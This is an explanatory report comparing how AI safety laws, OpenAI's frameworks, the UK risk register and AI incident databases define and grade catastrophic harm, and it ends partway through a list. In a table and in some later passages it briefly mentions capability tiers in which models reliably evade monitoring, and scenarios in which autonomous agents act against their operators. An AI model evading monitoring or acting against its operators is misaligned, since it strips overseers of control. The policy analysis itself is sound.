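New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers first passed it, set the bar for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that used much of the Californian text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

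The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, so it uses the same phrases to express intensity, breadth and likelihood. The amendment lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 51. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still listed New York's threshold as 100 people in July, four months after the amendment.

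New York's amended law is narrower than the first version in some ways and broader in others. The first version did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Harm counted if a developer's use, storage or release of a model "caused or materially enabled" it, and the text did not rule out adding up victims across events. The 500 small attacks with 2,500 deaths could have qualified in 2025 if they met the other conditions, but they cannot qualify now. The first version also covered autonomous conduct amounting to any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended version instead names four crimes and adds cyberattacks and loss of control.

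The treatment of likelihood changed more than the casualty figure did. The first version defined "critical harm" by outcome alone and addressed probability in other provisions. If a human attacker used the model to cause harm, the harm counted only if the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" replaced the old test. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone would use a model to make a nerve agent, few people would call that attack a probable consequence of releasing the model, but it could well be a foreseeable and material risk.

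The amended definition thus covers less probable dangers, but the law's requirements and penalties are now much weaker. In 2025 lawmakers had voted to ban a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendment removed this ban, which had set a limit on acceptable risk, though not a numerical one. Developers must now publish a framework, follow it, and report incidents. The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

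New York also repeats California's rule that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a listed company and the news took $5 billion off its market value, only the $200 million would count in either state.

To prepare to enforce its law, New York has opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in the other two laws.

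### Europe's systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of victims. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale" along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on the model to their customers.

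This definition relies mainly on breadth, expressed by the words "reach" and "at scale", but gives no number. "Reasonably foreseeable" expresses likelihood. The definition sets no minimum intensity, so a harm can be systemic even if nobody is physically hurt. A covert campaign that used an advanced model to sway elections in several countries could plausibly qualify. It would not count under California's SB 53, because it would injure nobody, destroy no property and involve none of the conduct listed in that law.

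The European definition is wider in some respects but has its own limits. If most banks used a simple model that refused loans to one ethnic group, the harm would affect fundamental rights at scale, but it would not depend on the abilities of the most advanced models, as the definition requires. A nerve gas attack that killed 60 people in one station would clear California's bar, but its effect on the EU market might be small. An official could answer that although the attack is local, the model's ability to help with one is available to all its customers.

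The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice settles that doubt. Published in July 2025, it is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also describes features that tend to make other risks systemic, such as high speed, cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse. These features only count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, whereas OpenAI's test requires harm to be immediate or irremediable.

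Signatories then identify risks, analyse them and decide whether to accept them. METR (2025) follows the same steps in an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. In the analysis, the developer models how each harm could come about, tests the AI model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. "Severity" in the Code is close to magnitude, because it can cover both how bad the harm is and how far it extends. The estimate may be a number, a range, a cell in a matrix or a verbal rating.

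With that freedom, one developer could report that a cyberattack is "unlikely" and its impact "high", while another could estimate a probability of 0.1% to 1% per year and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion. The second estimate is much more informative, but its expected harm still ranges from €1 million (0.001 × €1 billion) to €100 million (0.01 × €10 billion) a year.

To decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, the developer sets risk tiers for it. The tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the developer defines a dangerous ability before a model reaches it. The developer explains why a model at a given tier, with its safeguards, poses an acceptable risk, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and estimates. If the risk is not acceptable, the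 developer must reduce it before going ahead. The Code does not set an acceptable probability for any harm. Like the American states, the EU leaves that judgment to the developer, but it requires written reasons.

### OpenAI's second bar

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to cover both California's act and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI explains that the new framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

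The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the same term to a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses, if a model materially contributed to it. Using the lowest figures that fit each text, the legal threshold is about 39 times lower for people (2,000 ÷ 51) and 200 times lower for money.

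"Fatalities" leaves out the statute's "serious injury". The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and seriously injured about 50 others. A similar attack with expert-level help from a model would exceed California's figure, which counts the dead and the seriously injured together, but would fall far short of 50 fatalities. Most chemical attacks and industrial accidents injure many more people than they kill, so the omission can determine whether a harm near the bar meets it.

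The shorter wording probably has no legal effect. OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it manages catastrophic risks "as defined under" California's act, and that "systemic risk" in its framework means both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic ones. The clause about the 50 fatalities also begins with "including", so the figure is an example of what the definition covers. The wording could still mislead an employee who used that sentence alone to decide whether a scenario was bad enough to assess.

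### Two bars, nearly the same abilities

A lower bar for harm would probably cover weaker models. Every incident that kills 2,000 people also kills more than 50, so the chance of passing the legal bar is at least as high as the chance of passing OpenAI's own, if both count the same events. For example, a model might add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, but only 1 in 50,000 to the chance of one that kills at least 2,000. A company willing to accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would release this model under the higher bar but not under the lower one.

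OpenAI's capability thresholds hardly reflect this. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels that OpenAI set in the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

| Danger | High and Tier 2 | Critical and Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Same test: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Same test: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle alone |
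| Cyberattacks | Same abilities, but Tier 2 adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Same test: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or running new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| Self-improvement and loss of control | High: as useful as a mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher. Tier 2: expert-level work on long tasks and reliable evasion of monitoring | Critical: fully automated AI research. Tier 3: better than the best experts at most complex projects, with evasion that monitoring cannot rule out |
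| Manipulation | High: none. Tier 2: none | Critical: none. Tier 3: none |

If anything, the extra words make Tier 2 slightly narrower than High for cyberattacks. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, and Astra would fit the wording of Tier 3 equally well.

Using the same thresholds can reasonably be defended, because in biology one ability can lead to very different numbers of victims. A novice who made and released a contagious agent might infect three people or start an epidemic, depending on the strain, the weather and how quickly doctors noticed. The first model that makes 51 deaths plausible could easily be the first that makes 2,000 plausible. California's list of conduct also narrows the gap. The statute's casualty figure is low, but a model must also give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which is close to OpenAI's example of Tier 2, help "similar to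 direct interactions with subject matter experts".

The defence works less well for chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. The number of victims depends mainly on how much agent the attackers make and where they release it, so an attack with 51 victims is much easier than one with 2,000. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 1 if it offers only "minor uplift" or lowers barriers for experts, and its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The group that attacked the Tokyo subway included trained chemists, and such guidance might have helped them produce a purer agent. A model in the lowest tier could therefore have contributed to a catastrophe by California's standard. OpenAI could reply that much of this information is public and that the statute excludes public information. That is fair for textbook procedures but not for advice that solves a problem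 in a particular laboratory.

The case for a high threshold is also weaker for cyberattacks. California's law covers only attacks that no human meaningfully oversees, which would justify a high threshold for ability. But the Frontier Governance Framework is also used to comply with European law, and OpenAI's description of the danger includes lowering the barriers for human attackers. A ransomware gang could do $1 billion of damage with help from a model that cannot run a whole operation by itself.

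The most likely explanation is that OpenAI already had threat models, tests and staff for the High and Critical levels, and a second set of thresholds would have taken a lot of expert time for each new model. SB 53 allows this because it leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Still, one threshold is unlikely to suit both amounts of harm. If Tier 2 is the right point to start worrying about 51 victims, High is a cautious one for 2,000, but if High is right for 2,000, Tier 2 probably comes too late for 51, at least for chemical weapons. OpenAI has not published estimates of how many deaths a model at either level might cause, so outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

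The lower bar could still affect the safeguards. OpenAI says it considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A company that used a bar of 51 deaths would need stronger protections than one that used 2,000. But neither framework gives a figure for the risk that may remain, so readers cannot check whether OpenAI makes that adjustment.

The legal texts have changed which risks OpenAI covers, mostly through their lists of dangers. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four systemic risks, and it appears in the Frontier Governance Framework although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no tiers for it, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Loss of control is on both California's list and Europe's. In the Preparedness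 Framework, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were only subjects for further research, without High or Critical levels. They now contribute to tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI also describes as exploratory.

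## How do government risk registers combine likelihood and impact?

Many governments use a risk matrix to compare dangers as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, each divided into a few bands. The British government publishes one in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

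### Bands for likelihood and impact

Officials score each danger, such as flooding, by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because threats from attackers change faster. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets.

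The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands, including the small overlaps in the casualty column:

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
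| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood bands are the same in 2026. The impact bands seem unchanged too, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same upper limits for a score of 3.

Both scales are logarithmic. Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the likelihood by about five. Each step up the impact scale multiplies deaths by about five but cost by ten, so the cost treated as equivalent to one death doubles with every step, though officials may never have intended this. At the top of the first band, 8 deaths correspond to about £10 million, or £1.25 million each, while at the top of the fourth, 1,000 deaths correspond to £10 billion, or £10 million each.

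The bands can also be applied to the thresholds that companies and legislatures set. California's minimum of 51 victims would score 3 if all of them died and 2 if all of them survived with serious injuries. OpenAI's "thousands", read as 2,000 people, would score 5 for deaths and 4 for injuries. Unlike those two definitions, the British scale counts the dead and the injured separately, so it distinguishes two levels of intensity. Within the casualty column, however, a week of illness apparently counts as much as the loss of a leg.

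### How seven kinds of impact become one score

Officials assess seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each receives a score from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. An older method paper for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, lists several indicators for most dimensions. Human welfare, for example, includes evacuations and temporary shelter as well as deaths and casualties.

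The 2025 register gives no formula for combining the seven scores. The 2026 guide describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which suggests that the worst scores count most.

Risks with the same impact score can therefore do different kinds of harm. In the 2025 edition, an outbreak of a new infectious disease and a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease both have an impact score of 4. The first could cause up to 2,000 cases in Britain and kill up to a quarter of the patients, or 500 people. The second could lead to the slaughter of 1.9 million farm animals, and its scenario lists no human deaths.

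The invented attack on a city's water treatment shows how much the rule for combining scores can matter. The attack made 2,000 people ill for a week and killed nobody, so it scores 4 for casualties and 0 for deaths. One more patient would raise the casualty score to 5. If each illness costs £1,000 in care and lost work, the total is £2 million, which scores 1. If the overall impact is the highest of these three scores, it is 4, or "significant" on the register's scale. If officials took the average instead, it would be 1.7, which rounds to 2, or "limited".

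The likelihood score has a different weakness, in that it can hide the benefit of safeguards. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of the attack was 5 in 1,000, or 0.998% over the two-year period for deliberate attacks. The developer's safeguards reduced it to 2 in 1,000 per year, or 0.40% over two years (1 − 0.998²). Both figures score 2, so the attack stays in the same cell even though the safeguards prevent 60% of such attacks. If the model did not exist, the chance would be 1 in 1,000 per year, or just under 0.2% over two years. That scores 1, so the matrix would show that the model had made the attack more likely.

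### How much one cell can hide

In the cell for likelihood 4 and impact 3, the expected toll ranges from about 2 deaths (5% of 41) to 50 (25% of 200), roughly a 25-fold difference. Using different time periods for different risks widens the range further. A 4% chance scores 3 for both a flood, assessed over five years, and a bombing, assessed over two, although the chance per year is about 0.8% for the flood and 2% for the bombing.

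The range is much wider in the top row, which has no upper limit. In the 2025 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those patients die, causing up to 840,000 deaths. The 2026 guide puts the likelihood at 5–25%, so the expected toll is between 42,000 and 210,000 deaths over five years. A disaster with a 5% likelihood of killing 1,001 people could fall in the same cell, with an expected toll of about 50.

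The pandemic shares its cell with a failure of the water infrastructure. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the business continuity institute BCI, notes that this failure has a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood in the new edition. Officials raised its impact from the lowest score a year earlier to the highest, 5, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services. Such a large change shows that the estimates behind the grid can be very uncertain. To reflect uncertainty, officials give each score a confidence rating, and lines around each dot on the individual charts show how far the true position might be from the dot.

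Because the top impact row of a British-style matrix has no upper limit, OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths and Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 would both score 5.

The bottom of the likelihood scale causes a similar problem. The older method paper generally required a scenario to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For a deliberate attack, that is 0.002% over two years, so the lowest band would run from 0.002% to 0.2%, a hundredfold range. Many of the worst AI scenarios might fall within it.

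### When the lower cell holds the larger risk

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one scenario has a 1% chance of killing 201 people and another has a 5% chance of killing 200. Both score 3 for likelihood, and the first is one row higher for impact. But the first has an expected toll of about 2 deaths, compared with 10 for the second.

This can happen when two risks' cells share a row or a column, or when each risk is higher on one axis, but not when one risk is lower on both. For example, the highest expected toll for likelihood 3 and impact 3 is 10 deaths (5% of 200), and the lowest for likelihood 4 and impact 4 is 10.05 (5% of 201).

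Reversals matter more when an organisation converts the cells of a risk matrix into ratings. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning partnership, uses the national scores where it can and gives each risk a rating. It rates a large terrorist attack overseas that harms many British people "Low", with scores of 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. In another edition of its register, Staffordshire Prepared (2026) rates strategic hostage taking "Moderate", with a score of 2 on both scales.

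If deaths alone had determined the two impact scores, an attack (rated "Low") with a 30% chance of killing four people would have an expected toll of 1.2 deaths. A siege (rated "Moderate") with a 0.5% chance of killing 20 would have an expected toll of 0.1, making the "Low" risk twelve times as large. The real gap may be wider, because the register scores mainly domestic effects and an attack abroad could kill many more than four Britons. However, a county's emergency services would have little to do in such an attack, so a low rating may suit their purposes.

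In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) investigated whether a better grid could avoid such errors. He required only that every risk in the top category (red) have a higher expected harm than every risk in the bottom category (green), so a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Two risks on either side of such an edge can be almost equal on one axis and far apart on the other, like the scenarios with 201 and 200 deaths, so the green risk can have the higher expected harm.

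Cox then added two more requirements. A small increase in likelihood or impact should not move a risk straight from green to red, and cells that contain the same levels of risk should have the same colour as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the resulting theorem for project managers. Every cell in the lowest likelihood column and the lowest impact row must be green. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so it always contains some risks that are negligible however bad the outcome would be. A consistent matrix would therefore put all rare catastrophes in the bottom category, which is a problem for anyone worried about them. However, the proof assumes that impact has a maximum, and the top impact band of the British register has none.

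Risk matrices do worst when the more harmful events are also the less likely ones, which is common because large disasters are usually rarer than small ones. In Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix has axes that run from 0 to 1, each divided at 0.5, and the probability of each danger is 0.75 minus its impact. A danger at 0.375 on both axes falls in the "low" cell and has an expected harm (impact times probability) of 0.14. A danger with an impact of 0.65 and a probability of 0.1 falls in a "medium" cell, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Every "medium" danger has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, so tossing a coin would rank them better, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

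Many organisations multiply the two scores, which can add another error. On logarithmic scales like the British ones, adding the scores tracks expected deaths much better. Likelihood 2 with impact 4 and likelihood 3 with impact 3 both add up to 6, and a risk in the middle of either cell has an expected toll of about 2 deaths (0.45% of 450, or 2.2% of 90). Likelihood 1 with impact 5, a rare catastrophe, also adds up to 6, but multiplication scores it 5, compared with 9 for the moderate risk with likelihood 3 and impact 3.

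Matrices remain popular despite these flaws. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says they have become so common that everyone uses them without question. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, described a review of 30 oil-industry papers that used matrices and promoted them as best practice. The review discusses several known deficiencies, including range compression, where very different risks get the same rating, and centring bias, where assessors tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

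### A tool for planning

Defenders of matrices reply that ranking risks is not a matrix's main purpose. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of Cox's criticisms but argues that a matrix gets people in a workshop to discuss risks properly, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also points out that Cox did not recommend abandoning matrices. Cox advised people to use them "with caution" and to explain the judgments built into them.

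The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) similarly calls the British register "a planning tool" and not a prediction. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that government departments and local emergency planners use the underlying assessment to write response plans and build the capabilities they would need.

Expected deaths are a poor guide for emergency preparation. A hospital preparing for a chemical attack needs to know how many patients would arrive on the day. If it multiplied that number by a 1% probability of attack, it would prepare for only 1% of them. A matrix also keeps likelihood and impact separate, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

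The defence is weaker when officials use the cells to decide where effort goes. The older method paper divided the matrix into coloured zones. Risks in the red zone were likely to need a specific plan, while generic planning for common consequences was enough for those with limited or moderate impact. Officials used their judgment for significant but less likely risks. The 2026 guide also ranks risks, in a sense, by listing the "most significant risks" on the basis of likelihood and impact. Dividing a budget requires knowing how much each measure reduces the expected harm and what it costs, which a risk's position on the matrix doesn't show.

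### Where AI appears in the register

The British matrix has no separate entry for AI. The register covers "acute" risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It argues that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks. The government assesses them in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has a chapter on AI and does not use the matrix.

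In February 2026, the Cabinet Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Jarvis added that the science department had a separate AI risk register, covering risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The July edition of the main register still treated AI as a chronic risk.

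AI affects the scores of other risks. The 2026 guide warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and make them easier for new attackers. Officials must also provide evidence of how AI worsens the acute risks they assess. A new scenario in 2026 is a cyberattack on a water company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it has a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths. If AI doubled the chance of this attack from 8% to 16%, the expected number of deaths would also double, but the likelihood score would still be 4.

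The government has since begun to treat some AI dangers more like emergencies. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to handling. That describes an acute risk, and loss of control could reasonably be placed on the matrix. Officials would first have to choose an assessment period for it. It is unclear whether a model acting against its operators without a human attacker should count as an accident, with a five-year period, or as an attack, with a two-year one.

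### Approaches without a matrix

NIST, the American standards agency, lets organisations decide how to combine likelihood and impact. The first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This is close to Guide 51's definition, except that "magnitude" more naturally includes the number of victims. NIST advises organisations to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, and to set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources.

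NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on the organisation, its use of AI and the laws that apply to it. If two hospitals estimated that the same diagnostic system would cause one avoidable death a year, one could adopt it and the other reject it, and both would be following the framework. NIST does advise organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, but it gives no figure for "catastrophic". The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers choose what risks to accept, but requires them to define risk tiers in advance.

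China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, reportedly grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The setting is a rough guide to intensity, since a mistake in surgery can do far more harm than one in a film recommendation. Scale is a rough guide to breadth. The level of intelligence could affect both the size of a harm and its likelihood, but none of the three factors is itself a probability. This makes grading easier, because a regulator can find out how many people use a system without predicting accidents. But if these are the only factors, the grade describes inherent risk, before safeguards, rather than residual risk. Two equally capable medical systems with the same number of users would receive the same grade even if only one had good safeguards.

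The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. It reviews the evidence on each danger separately, from fraud and cyberattacks to biological weapons and loss of control, without scoring the dangers on a common scale or ranking them. The kinds of evidence differ too much for a simple ranking. Investigators can count cases of AI-assisted fraud, but experts disagree about whether a serious loss of control will ever happen.

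## How do incident databases grade harm that has happened?

Once a harm has happened, its likelihood is no longer in question, so graders need to judge only its intensity and breadth. Several public databases record such harms. The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own AI incident monitor. AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies, and a tracker at MIT adds grades to the AI Incident Database's records.

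### How a record gets its grade

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The database accepts any case that implicates an AI system in alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors.

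CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, graded some of the incidents as a separate step. In an early version of its taxonomy, two annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. In the field "Overall severity of harm", the database defines "Critical" as harm in which many people died or almost died, or which seriously disrupted, or nearly disrupted, financial, property, social or political interests at a national or global scale. This grade combines intensity and breadth and treats near misses like actual harm, so "Critical" could mean that 200 people died or that a payment network almost failed.

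CSET later planned to add the severity and spread of harm to its framework as two factors that users could combine. But it stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, so at most about a fifth of the incidents in the database in 2026 have any CSET classification. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents classified with the later version of the taxonomy, which separates tangible harms from intangible ones and past harms from possible future ones.

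The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Models then label each AI-related event, and each article about it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. Another model uses three of the articles to record the type and severity of harm. It does this when the event enters the monitor, so the recorded severity may still be "injury" if a victim dies two weeks later.

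*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the monitor's severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values that include hazard, injury and death. The field therefore measures intensity. The monitor also lists the kinds of people affected, such as consumers or workers, but its main fields do not include the number of people affected.

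The same paper sets out a form that anyone could use to report an incident. Seven of its 29 questions are compulsory, including the one on severity, which the person reporting chooses. The question on the number of people affected is optional, so a company could grade the severity of an incident involving its own system without saying how many people it harmed. Another optional question, on "breadth of deployment", covers how widely people use the system, not how many it harmed.

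Pownall, Prajapati and colleagues (2024) developed AIAAIC's taxonomy from documented incidents, with the wider public in mind. It sorts harms by type. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found existing databases too inconsistent to compare and proposed severity as a new field. This suggests that AIAAIC had no standard severity grade at that point.

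### The OECD's ladder

The severity values on the OECD's form come from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines five levels, two for harm that might happen and three for harm that has happened.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The event could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | The event could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
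| Incident | The event harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights |
| Serious incident | Someone dies, or the harm to health, property, communities, the environment or rights is serious, or the disruption of infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
| Disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

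An incident is classed as serious based on the intensity of the harm, so a single death is enough, while a disaster is defined by the breadth of harm relative to local resources. Fifty poisoned patients could be a disaster in a small town with one clinic, but a large city's hospitals might cope. The grades have no numerical thresholds, and Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

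The definitions also let small harms add up, because they cover a "series of events" as well as a single event. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only the victims of one incident.

### MIT's five levels

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, each on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misjudge some incidents.

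MIT FutureTech published definitions of the five levels for a survey of experts, based on work by CSET and Mylius. The tracker's own definitions may differ in places. Three of the ten categories show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained one of basic data |
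| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

"Severity" means different things in different parts of this table. The two lowest levels of physical harm are defined by intensity, the upper three by the number of deaths, and the middle levels for privacy by breadth. The invented attack on a city's water supply killed nobody, so its physical harm would be "minor" at most, below an accident that killed one person. The scale separates very large harms better than the British risk matrix does. On this scale, 2,000 deaths would score 4 and a pandemic like COVID-19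 would score 5, whereas both get the top score on the British matrix. But a loss of $50 billion has no level, because the financial scale jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026. The data had separate fields for severity and the number of people. Each incident had 30 ratings, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm of each of ten types. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated level 1 and ten were rated level 5. If level 5 began at $100 billion in the tracker too, those ten incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. More likely, the tracker's bands are lower or the model misjudged some incidents.

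The ratings are less complete than they look. MIT explains that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a 1 may mean that the financial loss was small, that there was none, or that the news article did not mention money.

Giudici and colleagues ranked the types of harm by how unevenly incidents were spread across the five levels, and suggested that those at the top might deserve closer examination. Environmental harm came first, with an index of 0.4612. Their formula gives 0.4619 when every incident has the lowest rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so environmental harm came first because almost every incident did negligible damage to the environment. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* showed just one incident above the lowest level for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself indicate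 greater severity or more victims.

### How far graders agree

Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by more in a few. Differences were more common for harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to democratic norms. An error of one point is large, because each step from level 2 to level 4 in the financial column multiplies the loss by 100. MIT now reports that its model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and plans to publish the study.

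Other researchers have measured agreement on related questions, usually with an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. On a random sample of 150, agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm but only 0.58 for whether an incident carried a worst-case risk. In 8.4% of all the incidents, the news reports did not give enough detail to assign one of the study's own categories of harm.
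- *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents, starting with 16 incidents. Agreement between its human coders ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and was weakest on the fields about harm. Agreement between ChatGPT and the humans was about 0.55.
- Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a language model whether incidents matched a given question. For injuries from self-driving cars, average agreement was 0.56 between humans and 0.69 between the model and humans. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. Only three or four people rated each topic.

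People seem to agree fairly well on what kind of harm occurred and less well on how bad it could have been. None of the three studies tested agreement on a five-level severity scale, so Mylius's rough estimate is still the best evidence on that.

### Incidents that companies must report

Laws use categories of incident to decide what a company has to tell the authorities. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" closely resembles the OECD's. In the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reproduce, an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

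- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
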